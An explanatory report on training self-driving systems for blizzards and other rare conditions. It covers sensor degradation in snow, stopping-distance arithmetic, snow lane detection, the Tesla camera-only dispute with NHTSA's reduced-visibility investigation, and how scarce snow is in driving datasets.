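# Training automated driving systems for rare conditions: how much data do blizzards and other edge cases need?

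## What does it mean to train a driving system, and what makes a condition rare?

Automated driving systems drive road vehicles without a human watching the road. Developers build them largely by machine learning. They run a great deal of recorded and simulated driving through a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and adjust the parameters until the network's output is close to the right answer. Most of that driving is in ordinary weather. It is an open question whether more data, more varied data or longer training can make such a system competent in conditions that are rare in its training data. Blizzards are a good test case because they are dangerous, well defined and uncommon in most cities.

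### Who is driving, and where

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, and keep performing it, within limits the developer has set. Driver assistance also steers and brakes, sometimes very well, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible.

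SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the car controls speed and steering while the driver stays fully engaged. Millions of vehicles already have it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, as NHTSA explains it to consumers, the occupants are passengers and the system works only in a limited area. Robotaxis operate this way. A Level 5 system would drive on any road in any conditions.

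The difference between driver assistance and automation matters more in snow than on a dry road. When falling snow hides the lane markings from a driver-assistance system, the driver should already be watching the road and can take over. A Level 4 car may have nobody in it, so it has to handle the snow itself or stop somewhere safe and stay there.

Every system short of Level 5 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which its developer designed it to drive. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) lists geography, traffic, speed and roadways as typical limits. The web guide *Driving Automation Definitions* gives examples: one feature might cover traffic jams on freeways, and another a single neighbourhood in good weather. The guide treats the stated domain as a promise by the developer to the public. A developer can therefore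 legitimately deal with blizzards by excluding them from the domain. The developer is then promising that the car will not drive in one, and somebody has to make sure it doesn't, because a trip that starts in dry weather may end in snow.

### The parts of a driving system and how they learn

Engineers usually describe driving as a series of stages. For example, a car may be following a cyclist on a city street, with a van stopped in the lane ahead of her. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception identifies objects in the data, such as the cyclist, van, kerb and lane line. Localisation works out where the car is, for example by matching the sensor data against a stored map. Prediction estimates what others will do next, in this case that the cyclist will swing out around the van. Planning chooses a path and a speed,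 such as hanging back until she has passed the van, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Sources divide the stages slightly differently. NHTSA lists sensing, perception, planning and control, while Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, treats prediction as a separate stage.

In a modular design, each stage is a separate piece of software with a fixed hand-over to the next. If the car brakes unnecessarily, an engineer can check whether perception reported a phantom object or planning misjudged a real one. The drawback, according to Kapse, is that one stage's mistakes carry over into the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision. The hand-overs also lose information. A perception module typically passes on a box and a label for each object, and "car, 40 metres ahead" leaves out the slush the car's wheels are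 throwing up. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to the quality of the plan.

An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain of separate modules with one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or, in some versions, directly into steering and throttle commands. An early example, ALVINN from 1989, took in a video image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units and output how sharply to turn. Modern versions are far larger, and many keep recognisable intermediate products, such as a map of occupied space. Guan and colleagues still count these as end-to-end because developers train the parts together for the sake of the final plan, so the two designs differ by degree. With separate modules,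 developers can ask how much snow data each module needs, but in a jointly trained network it may be unclear which part failed.

Perception modules learn mostly from labelled images. People mark the cars and pedestrians in many thousands of pictures, and training adjusts the network until its marks agree with theirs. A network can learn this way only what somebody has labelled, which is a problem in heavy snow because the labeller may not be able to see the pedestrian.

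*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two main ways to train end-to-end driving models, imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded human driving. Each training example, or demonstration, is a short clip that pairs the sensor data with the path the human then took, and training reduces the difference between the model's path and the human's. Guan and colleagues consider this the most scalable kind of training because recordings of people driving are plentiful. But a recording contains only one driver's choice, even where several might have been safe. The view from the car also may not show which path to take. At a junction, the same view can be paired with turning left, turning right or carrying straight on, so developers had to give the model a route instruction as well.

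Reinforcement learning needs no human recordings. The model drives, receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. This takes a lot of trial and error, including crashes, so it is well suited to simulation. The simulator may be a hand-built virtual town or a world model, which is a generative model that predicts how a scene will unfold. Either way, the driving model can learn only from the kinds of snow that the simulator contains. Kapse describes training a model by imitation first and then refining it with reinforcement learning. To improve a finished model's driving in snow, a developer can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand snowy clips.

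### What "rare" means

Most driving is repetitive. The rest is the long tail, made up of many kinds of situation that are individually rare but collectively common. A driver may go years without encountering a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but a fleet of thousands of cars will encounter situations like these all the time. An edge case is one such situation that a system may handle badly because its training data contained little or nothing similar, such as a snowplough reversing towards the car out of a cloud of snow it has thrown up.

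Rarity in this sense is a property of the training data and only indirectly of the world. Snow is rare for a model trained in Phoenix but routine for one trained through a winter in Buffalo. Weather is also an awkward part of the long tail because, unlike a mattress on the road, it can change every other situation. A model may meet pedestrians, merging lorries or ambulances in heavy snow, and examples of each combination run out quickly. How much data it needs depends largely on whether it must see these combinations in training or can put together what it has learned about snow and about ambulances separately.

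A model trained on summer driving in California meets a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, when it drives in Michigan in January. Imitation learning adds another shift, caused by the model's own errors. Human drivers seldom drift half a metre towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. Guan and colleagues explain that once the model drifts, it is in a state that its training barely covered, so it makes further errors, which compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. The developers of ChauffeurNet responded by adding artificial disturbances to the training data so that the model could learn to recover. Examples of recovery are presumably even scarcer for icy roads, since few people skid deliberately to collect data.

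Generalisation is good performance on situations that were not in the training data. A model trained on snow in Detroit that also drives well in snow in Denver has generalised, at least that far. Overfitting means fitting the particulars of the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers. If the only hundred snow clips in a dataset come from one street, further training on them may teach the model that street's bend and parked cars but little about snow, even as its error on those clips keeps falling.

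Whether testers notice a model's mistake depends on the type of test. In open-loop evaluation, the model never drives, and testers compare its planned path with what the human driver did. Suppose the human brakes early for a bus on a snowy street and the model plans to brake a second later. The testers record an error of a few metres, but the next frame still comes from the human's position, at a safe distance from the bus. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, in simulation or on a road, and each of its outputs affects what it meets next. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws the distinction this way. In a closed-loop test, braking late would bring the car closer to the bus and might cause a collision.

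Closed-loop testing has its own weakness, because the simulated drivers may behave unrealistically, whereas open-loop tests are simple and use real trajectories, as a comparison in *DriveE2E* (2025) points out. The DriveE2E benchmark is a compromise in which the tested car moves through a simulated scene while the other vehicles replay recorded tracks, so they do not react when the car cuts in front of them.

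Guan and colleagues put little trust in open-loop scores alone, partly because a model can score well by extrapolating from the car's own motion while making little use of the cameras. Such a model could appear competent in a snowstorm that blocks its cameras' view. They also cite Fail2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark on which strong models did much worse when testers shifted the conditions between paired scenes. The overall driving score had hidden this drop.

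### What counts as a blizzard

The US National Weather Service defines a blizzard more strictly than everyday speech, in which any bad snowstorm can be one. It requires sustained winds or frequent gusts of at least 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), with snow and blowing snow that frequently cut visibility to less than a quarter of a mile (400 metres), for three hours or more. According to the Service's *Winter Storms and Blizzards*, heavy snowfall and severe cold are common in blizzards but not necessary, and strong wind can create a "ground blizzard" by lifting old snow off the ground. Snowfall amount is used to classify winter storms instead. The Detroit office's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions* generally counts a fall of at least 6 inches in 6 to 9 hours, or 8 inches in 12 hours or more, as a winter storm.

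This definition fits training data badly. It sets only an upper limit on visibility, a quarter of a mile. A car at 60 miles per hour takes 15 seconds to cover that distance, which is ample time to stop on a dry road. A whiteout in which the driver cannot see the end of the bonnet is also a blizzard, but it poses a very different problem. The definition also requires the storm to last three hours. A training clip is far shorter, so nobody can tell from the clip alone whether it shows a blizzard or a passing squall.

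The definition also doesn't cover the road surface, which differs a good deal between related conditions. Light snow, which the National Weather Service calls flurries when it is brief and hardly settles, adds specks to the sensor data but otherwise changes the street little. When snow covers the road under a clear sky, visibility may be good, but the lane markings are hidden and the tyres grip less well. Black ice doesn't reduce visibility, but it sharply lowers the friction coefficient, the ratio of the greatest grip between tyre and road to the load on the tyre. The Service warns that freezing fog can form black ice and that the ice is difficult to see. Michael Muccilli, a meteorologist with the Service, adds in National Geographic's *What is black ice?* that it can be present without precipitation. It often comes in patches, so a car can lose almost all its grip in a split second.

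Waymo, the robotaxi company, calls snow "a spectrum of conditions" in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), ranging from a light dusting to a whiteout in the air and including snow cover and icy patches on the ground. Hours of snow are therefore a poor measure of training data. A thousand hours of flurries over gritted streets would probably teach a model little about black ice and not much about whiteouts.

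### Three questions in one

How much data a blizzard needs is really three questions, and their answers come in different units.

How much data a system needs to become competent in a blizzard is a question about training, and the answer would be a number of clips or hours. Researchers approach it with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas (usually power laws) for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows.

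The amount of evidence needed to show that a system is competent, measured in miles driven or scenarios passed, may be very different from the amount of data needed to train it. A system could become good at driving in blizzards years before anyone had watched it do so often enough to be sure, because blizzards are as rare in testing as in training. Regulators have begun to specify what the evidence should show. New United Nations rules would require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reported in June, and manufacturers would have to demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. The rules are still a draft, and in a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object.

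Somebody has to choose the visibility or grip below which the car pulls over or never sets out, and that choice is part of the operational design domain. More data alone does not settle it. Human drivers are hard to use as a benchmark here, because a competent driver often stays at home in a blizzard.

Engineers disagree about how much training can achieve. Some hold that with enough varied data, a system will learn to drive as well in bad weather as in good. Others hold that it must also rely on sensors, built-in structure or operating limits. Kapse calls it nearly impossible for imitation learning to cover every driving scenario in training. Waymo trains on snowy miles, but it also relies on three kinds of sensor, heating elements that help keep them clear, and local guidelines for when its cars will operate.

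## What does a blizzard change for a car that drives itself?

In a blizzard, snow in the air weakens the signals a self-driving car's sensors receive and adds false readings. Snow on the ground hides the lane, reduces the tyres' grip and changes where other people drive and walk. More training can make up for only some of these effects, because sometimes the information the car needs never reaches its sensors.

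### Falling snow and the sensors

When a laser pulse from the car's lidar hits a nearby snowflake, the sensor records a point in mid-air where there is nothing to avoid. Park and Shim (2026) describe in *LIORNet* how large numbers of these false points disrupt object detection, tracking and localisation.

Snow also weakens the pulses that get through. The strength of an echo from a surface at distance R is proportional to e^(−2σR)/R², where σ measures how much light the snow removes per metre. The exponent includes a 2 because the light travels through the snow to the surface and back. By a common convention, visibility V is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5 per cent, which gives σ ≈ 3/V.

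If a lidar can only just detect an object at 200 metres in clear air, it loses that object beyond about 97 metres when visibility is 400 metres, the upper limit for a blizzard. The detection range falls to 48 metres at a visibility of 100 metres, and to 22 metres at a visibility of 30 metres. These idealised estimates exclude the false points and assume that snow removes laser light at the same rate as visible light, which is roughly right because flakes are far larger than the wavelength of either.

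In a camera image, contrast fades more slowly, as e^(−σR), because light from the object crosses the snow only once. At a visibility of 100 metres, a black van 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast and is still fairly easy to see. A pale van at the same distance that started with a fifth of the black van's original contrast is down to about 4 per cent, so it may vanish into the background. Slush can obscure a camera's view more than falling snow does, because one splash can cover much of the small lens, whatever the visibility. Waymo, in *What's in the forecast* (2022), compares the droplets, dirt and ice on its sensors to the mess on a human driver's windscreen.

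Snow in the air interferes less with radar. Automotive radar commonly uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and dry snow weakens the signal little, although wet snow or ice on the radar's cover can block part of it. But radar is poor at separating objects by direction. An antenna can distinguish two directions only if they differ by roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is about 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a pedestrian may merge with the parked car beside her. Radar measures distance and speed well, which helps if she is moving.

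*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off: in bad weather, cameras lose visibility and lidar returns become sparse and unstable, while radar is more robust but gives only coarse geometric cues. The paper also points out that the sensors' readings start to conflict. If the lidar shows an obstacle and the radar shows an empty lane, the software needs a way to decide between them.

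### Snow on the road

Snow on the ground can make it harder for the car to work out where it is. If the car does this by matching lane markings and kerbs to a stored map, snow can hide everything it needs to match. Snow can also cause false matches, for example when the car mistakes a ploughed snowbank for a kerb that is actually a metre away. Buildings, signs and lamp posts stay visible for longer, so a map that includes them should work better. Ordinary satellite positioning is a poor substitute in a city, where it can be wrong by several metres and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide.

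Other road users also stop following the lanes and pavements on the map. Drivers follow the wheel tracks of earlier vehicles, even when the tracks straddle two lanes, and pedestrians walk in the road when snow blocks the pavement. A car that predicts their paths from the lane layout will get those paths wrong even if it locates itself exactly.

A blizzard also reduces grip, so the car needs more distance to stop. The braking distance from speed v is v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h, a car needs about 14 metres at μ = 0.7, a reasonable value for dry asphalt. It needs 49 metres at μ = 0.2, typical of packed snow, and 98 metres at μ = 0.1, closer to ice. Real friction coefficients vary a good deal with temperature and tyres.

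Low friction also limits what other road users can do. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a red light 30 metres away can stop on dry asphalt, but on packed snow it will slide through. A prediction model trained only on data from dry roads would probably predict that the car will stop.

Grip also limits cornering speed. The highest speed on a level bend of radius r is √(μgr), so a car that can take a bend with a 50-metre radius at 67 km/h on dry asphalt can take it at only 31 km/h when μ = 0.15. Steering and braking share the tyres' grip, so a car cornering at that limit cannot brake without starting to slide.

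### Stopping within what the car can see

In poor visibility, a car can drive safely only if it can stop within the distance it can see. The braking formula gives the highest speed that allows this as √(2μgs), where s is the sight distance. With 30 metres of sight and μ = 0.15, that speed is about 34 km/h if the brakes act the instant an obstacle appears. If sensing, computation and brake response together take one second, the limit falls to 29 km/h.

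Other circumstances lower the safe speed further. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels about a third of the available grip, and the limit is 28 km/h even if the car brakes without delay. On a narrow road, an oncoming car may need half the visible distance to stop, which leaves each car 15 metres and limits it to 24 km/h.

By the same arithmetic, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour (97 km/h) with μ = 0.1 needs about 367 metres to stop, plus 27 metres for a one-second delay. The total of about 394 metres is just within the quarter of a mile (402 metres) of visibility in the mildest conditions that count as a blizzard.

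To use the formula, the car needs values for sight distance and friction. For sight distance, Waymo compared its cars' sensor readings with those from dedicated visibility instruments and derived a numerical measure of visibility that each car can calculate as it drives. Public weather stations are a poor alternative because they are usually at airports, and conditions a few miles away can be quite different. Waymo's main example is San Francisco fog, and the company gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how well the measure would work in blowing snow. Friction is harder to measure ahead of time because most of the evidence about grip comes from using it, although developers can train models to estimate friction from the tyres' response.

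### Missing and unfamiliar signals

More training helps when the sensor data contains a signal that the model hasn't yet learned to recognize. Suppose a pedestrian in a snowstorm still changes the camera image, but in a way that doesn't appear in the model's sunny training data. With enough snowy examples, the model can learn to recognize her.

Training cannot help in the same way when the signal is absent. If slush covers the lens, the image is the same whether or not a pedestrian is there, so it doesn't change the probability that one is. A larger model or another million clips would not fix this. The model could still learn that pedestrians are common near bus stops, which would be a good reason to slow down near one, but it could not tell whether somebody is standing at a particular stop. To find that out, the car needs a different sensor or a clean lens. Without either, it has to slow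 down until it is close enough to see, or stop.

In many real cases, the signal is weak but still present. Software can combine several frames, because the flakes move from one frame to the next while a parked car stays put. Averaging n independent frames improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, so ten frames improve it about threefold. But a lidar that scans ten times a second needs a second to collect them, and at 34 km/h the car travels 9 metres in that time, nearly a third of the 30 metres it can see.

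False lidar points from snowflakes are a problem mostly because driving systems are unfamiliar with them, and software can remove many of them. Park and Shim's method starts by marking dim points as possible snow. It keeps only those with almost no reflectivity, then drops from the candidates any that lie on the edge of a structure or in a dense cluster, since those probably belong to real objects. The method automatically labels the remaining points as snow and uses these labels to train a neural network, so people don't have to mark snowflakes one by one. Park and Shim report that the network was more accurate and faster than the best existing filters on two datasets recorded in real winter weather.

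When a snowflake blocks a lidar pulse, filtering out the false point does not reveal what was behind the flake, unless the lidar also picked up a later echo from the same pulse. Park and Shim note that filters based on the spacing of points also tend to discard real objects at long range. A distant pedestrian in dark clothing may return only a few faint, scattered points that look like snow.

A signal can be missing from one sensor but present in another. Yan and colleagues' benchmark therefore labels each object as fully, partly or not observable for each of the camera, lidar and radar. They also trained a model, first on normal weather and then on fog, rain, sleet and snow, and report that its answers improved. This is some evidence that training helps when at least one sensor still detects something. However, they tested the model with multiple-choice questions, and they say that good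 answers would not establish that it can drive.

### Finding the lane without its markings

When snow buries the lane markings, a car can sometimes use another cue to locate them. In *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 1-metre-high posts that line rural roads in Germany. The posts stand half a metre outside the lane marking, and each lane on this type of road is 3.5 metres wide, so software that finds the posts can work out where the markings are.

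The method detects the posts with a camera or lidar and joins each post to the next with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by four points:

B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²tP₁ + 3(1−t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the two posts, and t runs from 0 at P₀ to 1 at P₃. P₁ and P₂ set the curve's direction at each post. Shifting the curve half a metre towards the road gives the outer edge of the lane. The distance between the left and right posts gives the number of lanes. If they are 8 metres apart, subtracting the two half-metre offsets leaves 7 metres, enough for two lanes.

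Existing lane datasets had hardly any snow-covered roads, so the team generated 80,000 frames in CARLA, a driving simulator. A quarter of the frames show summer, and the rest are split equally among three levels of snow. At the heaviest level, neither markings nor asphalt is visible. The table gives results for that level on roads with posts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The image score counts points within 5 pixels of the right place, and the 3D score measures position in the world.

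| Method | Score | Before snow training | After snow training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detected directly by camera (SCNN) | Image | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Lane detected directly by camera (SCNN) | 3D | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Posts detected by camera (YOLOv5) | 3D | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Posts detected by lidar (PV-RCNN) | 3D | 0.74 | 0.74 |

SCNN, an existing lane detector, scored 0.92 in the image and 0.94 in 3D in summer, but its scores collapsed in heavy snow, which hid the lane markings. Training on snow brought the image score back to 0.75, and to 0.85 on roads without posts, so other cues to the lane's position must have remained, probably the trees and snowbanks beside the road. The 3D score recovered only to 0.28. The detector had learned roughly where the lane lay in the picture but seldom placed it accurately on the ground, and a car needs that position to steer.

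The posts gave much better 3D positions. The camera detector failed completely until it was trained on snow data. The lidar detector did just as well without snow training as with it, so using lidar removed the need for snow data, at least for this task. This is presumably because a post keeps its shape in winter while its appearance against the background changes.

These results come from simulations on a single generated map, so the detectors may partly have learned that map's roads. The method also needs enough visible posts, and many roads have none. Gamerdinger and colleagues could extend the curve only about 10 metres beyond the last post before errors became large. German posts usually stand 50 metres apart on straight roads, so a car that can see only 30 metres ahead would often detect just one pair, with no second pair to connect it to.

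### The dispute over camera-only driving

Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), usually called FSD, is a driver-assistance system.

Supporters of using only cameras mainly argue that radar adds noise, because it can report obstacles that are not there or contradict the cameras, and that humans drive with their eyes. Critics reply that a car with only cameras has no backup when they fail. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls Tesla's system essentially blind in sun glare, fog or dust.

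The point about noise is partly valid. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one hazard in ten and each report one phantom obstacle every 1,000 kilometres, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either sensor reports something misses only one hazard in a hundred, but it brakes for two phantoms every 1,000 kilometres. If it waits for both sensors to agree, it almost never brakes for a phantom but misses 19 hazards in a hundred. Supporters of combined sensors can reply that software need not follow either rule, because it can learn, for instance, to rely more on radar when the sun is shining into the camera. Combining sensors would help less in a blizzard than these figures suggest, because the same snow can degrade both at once.

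The comparison with human eyes supports the view that cameras can be enough on a clear day, but it is less persuasive in bad weather, because people with good eyesight crash more often in snow. Gamerdinger and colleagues write that rain and snow can raise accident and injury rates by 70 to 80 per cent. A car that saw only as well as a person would have the same disadvantage.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, may accept part of this. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying reporting by the website Electrek, he conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone. He reportedly maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time. The account is third-hand, so it deserves some caution.

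In a post on X, Tesla also argued that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That much data could help FSD interpret unfamiliar signals, but it can't replace the useful detail that a camera fails to record when the sun blinds it.

The American regulator NHTSA is examining how FSD behaves when its cameras cannot see properly. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, it closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (two documents, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents that might be related.

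The alleged defect is in the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver, not in the lack of radar. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

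Those crashes involved glare, fog and airborne dust, not snow, so they are only indirect evidence about blizzards. They also can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA has not published how far FSD drives in such conditions and suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. Still, the same mechanism applies in snow. Radar would probably have helped with glare, which does not affect it. A camera-only car could also have avoided some of the danger by detecting in time that its cameras were obscured or blinded. Tesla said in April 2025 that a camera technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Even if that is right, the technique would not help a camera see through slush.

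In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA makes a distinction similar to the one between unfamiliar and missing signals. It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that wipers can deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness. NHTSA asks how far Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train its warning software. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

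NHTSA also asks whether Tesla stands by its post saying FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". The post was a reply to a video of a drive in poor visibility, but one successful drive is little evidence of how often FSD would fail in such conditions. The agency further requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras.

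Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still listed no outcome for the analysis, and there appears to have been no recall or closure by early December.

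## How rare is heavy snow in driving data, and can more driving cover the rare cases?

Most of the main public driving datasets contain little or no snow, and the few that specialise in it cover a handful of days or a single area. Larger private collections can hold hundreds of hours on snowy roads, but very little of that is likely to be in blizzards, which are short and tend to keep people at home. If snow produced a limited number of situations, more driving would eventually cover them all. Engineers disagree about whether it does, and about whether a system needs examples of every situation to handle it.

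### Snow in the public datasets

Two of the best-known research datasets were released without any snow. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) describe the first in *nuScenes*. It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with rain in 19.4 per cent of the annotated frames and darkness in 11.6 per cent. The team chose routes to capture sun, rain and clouds. Boston gets plenty of snow, so its absence is presumably due to when the cars were driven. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) present the second, the Waymo Open Dataset, in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*. It has 1,150 scenes of the same length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, which they count by city and time of day but not by weather. Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020) report in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* that they found no snow sequences in either dataset.

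Snow is rare in other datasets too. *Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) compares 14 datasets and subsets, of which only three include falling snow. In *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about safety-critical driving scenes, 97 per cent of the items show sunny, clear, cloudy or lightly rainy scenes, and all other conditions share the remaining 3 per cent.

BDD100K has more snow because ordinary drivers recorded it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, gathered 100,000 clips of 40 seconds, about 1,100 hours, from tens of thousands of drivers, many of whom went out in bad weather. *REVISE* (2020) reports that 10 per cent of the images from New York City are tagged "snowy", but only 0.3 per cent of those from Northern California. The tag does not record how heavy the snow was. Fog is much rarer than snow. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) counts just 13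 foggy images in the validation set of 10,000.

Researchers built four datasets to include bad weather. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) selected 4,006 images, including 1,000 in snow, from stretches of intense bad weather during several days of driving in Switzerland. Annotators used the rest of the video and a clear-weather picture of the same place to label objects that the snow obscured. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 3,300 hours for the snow images alone.

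Pitropov and colleagues' CADC dataset has 75 short drives in the Waterloo region of Ontario, 57 of them on snow-covered roads. The drives took place on three days and cover about 20 km in total. Their roughly 33,000 lidar scans, recorded at ten a second, amount to 55 minutes. The team graded snowfall by the number of lidar points near the car that a snow filter removed. Snowfall counted as light if the filter removed 25 to 249 points and extreme if it removed 750 or more.

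Kurup and Bos (2021) collected the Winter Adverse Driving dataSet (WADS), described in *DSOR*, on Michigan's Keweenaw peninsula, which gets over 200 inches (5 metres) of snow a year and has frequent whiteouts. They chose it because severe weather is infrequent and hard to predict in most places. The labelled part of the dataset is still small. *LiSnowNet* (2022) reports 1,828 labelled scans, which come in sequences of about 100, so there are roughly 18 sequences.

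The Boreas dataset from Burnett and colleagues has 44 drives covering over 350 km, most of it on one Toronto route that the team repeated for a year. It includes falling snow, but its labels for cars, cyclists and pedestrians come only from sunny weather. Researchers can use it to test whether a car can determine its position in snow, but they can't use those labels to train a network to recognize pedestrians in snow.

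### What 5 per cent of a large dataset amounts to

The chip company NVIDIA has much more data. For *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on sets of 16 to 8,192 hours of its recordings. The largest set covers over 400,000 km in more than ten countries. About 70 per cent of it is on dry roads, 25 per cent on wet roads and 5 per cent on snow or ice, and the team checked that the smaller sets have the same proportions.

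Five per cent of 8,192 hours is about 410 hours, and 5 per cent of 16 hours is 48 minutes. Both figures are based on the road surface, so they include driving in sunny weather after a storm.

Far fewer hours combine snow with other conditions. Nine per cent of NVIDIA's driving is at night and 4 per cent is on rural roads. If those shares hold in snow, the largest set has 37 hours of snowy driving at night, of which about an hour and a half is on rural roads. The 16-hour set has 10 seconds. The true figures could be higher, since winter nights are long, or lower, since people avoid dark country roads in snow.

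Five per cent is not a low share by the standards of ordinary driving. From 2007 to 2016, an average of about 4 per cent of US crashes happened in falling snow or sleet, according to the Federal Highway Administration. If snow raises the accident rate by 75 per cent, the middle of Gamerdinger and colleagues' range, only about 2.3 per cent of American driving happens in those conditions. Naumann and colleagues deliberately matched their data to real-world driving, so it contains little snow because people rarely drive in snow.

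Blizzards are even rarer in any one place, although not in the country as a whole. Coleman and Schwartz, in *An Updated Blizzard Climatology of the Contiguous United States* (2017), counted 713 blizzards over 55 winters, about 13 a winter. If a town had one six-hour blizzard a year, a car driven there at random times would spend 0.07 per cent of its hours in a blizzard, or about five and a half hours out of 8,192. Few towns have a blizzard every year, and few people drive at random times, so a general collection of that size probably includes less blizzard driving.

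### Why storms count for more than hours

The number of hours in a dataset also overstates how much a network can learn from it, because clips from the same storm share the same kind of snow, much the same traffic and often the same street. For example, CADC has 75 labels of a horse and buggy, but they all come from a single buggy that the car filmed repeatedly.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n clips come in groups of m, and any two clips from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the clips carry as much information about an average as

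n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose NVIDIA's 410 snowy hours came from 40 storms, and take ρ as 0.1. Cut into 20-second pieces, the recordings make about 74,000 clips, but they are worth only about 400 independent ones. Recording twice as many hours in the same 40 storms would add a single clip's worth. Spreading the original 410 hours over 80 storms would nearly double the value, to about 790.

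The number of storms and the correlation here are invented, and the formula applies to estimating an average, such as an error rate. Training is more complicated because a network can learn something from seeing the same street again. In both cases, though, returns diminish because another hour in the same storm contains little that is new after the first few hours.

By this measure, some small datasets are better than their size suggests. Among BDD100K's 10,000 images with pixel-level labels, Sakaridis and colleagues count 765 in snow. Each comes from a different clip, and the clips come from many drivers, so the images probably cover far more storms and streets than CADC's 7,000 labelled frames. However, BDD100K's labels are less reliable, according to Sakaridis and colleagues. In ACDC, any two images from the same recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, which removes near-duplicates,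 but the recordings come from only a few days in Switzerland and so can't cover many storms.

The variety of places also matters. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) extends the Toronto work to nine routes and 643 km, and tests how snowbanks affect localisation. Park and Shim recorded a new lidar dataset in conditions from ordinary snow up to official heavy-snow warnings, so snow intensity is at least tied to a public standard.

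Pooling the small datasets helps less than it might, because they differ in more than weather. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) compares cars in two snowy datasets, CADC and a version of WADS, with cars in KITTI, an older clear-weather dataset. The three datasets were recorded with different lidars, and the cars in the snowy ones are farther away on average and differ in size from those in KITTI. If a detector does worse on CADC than on KITTI, the cause may be CADC's coarser lidar, which has 32 beams against KITTI's 64, as much as the snow. The version of WADS labels only cars, because other road users were too sparse in the snowy scenes, so it has no labeled examples of pedestrians in heavy snow.

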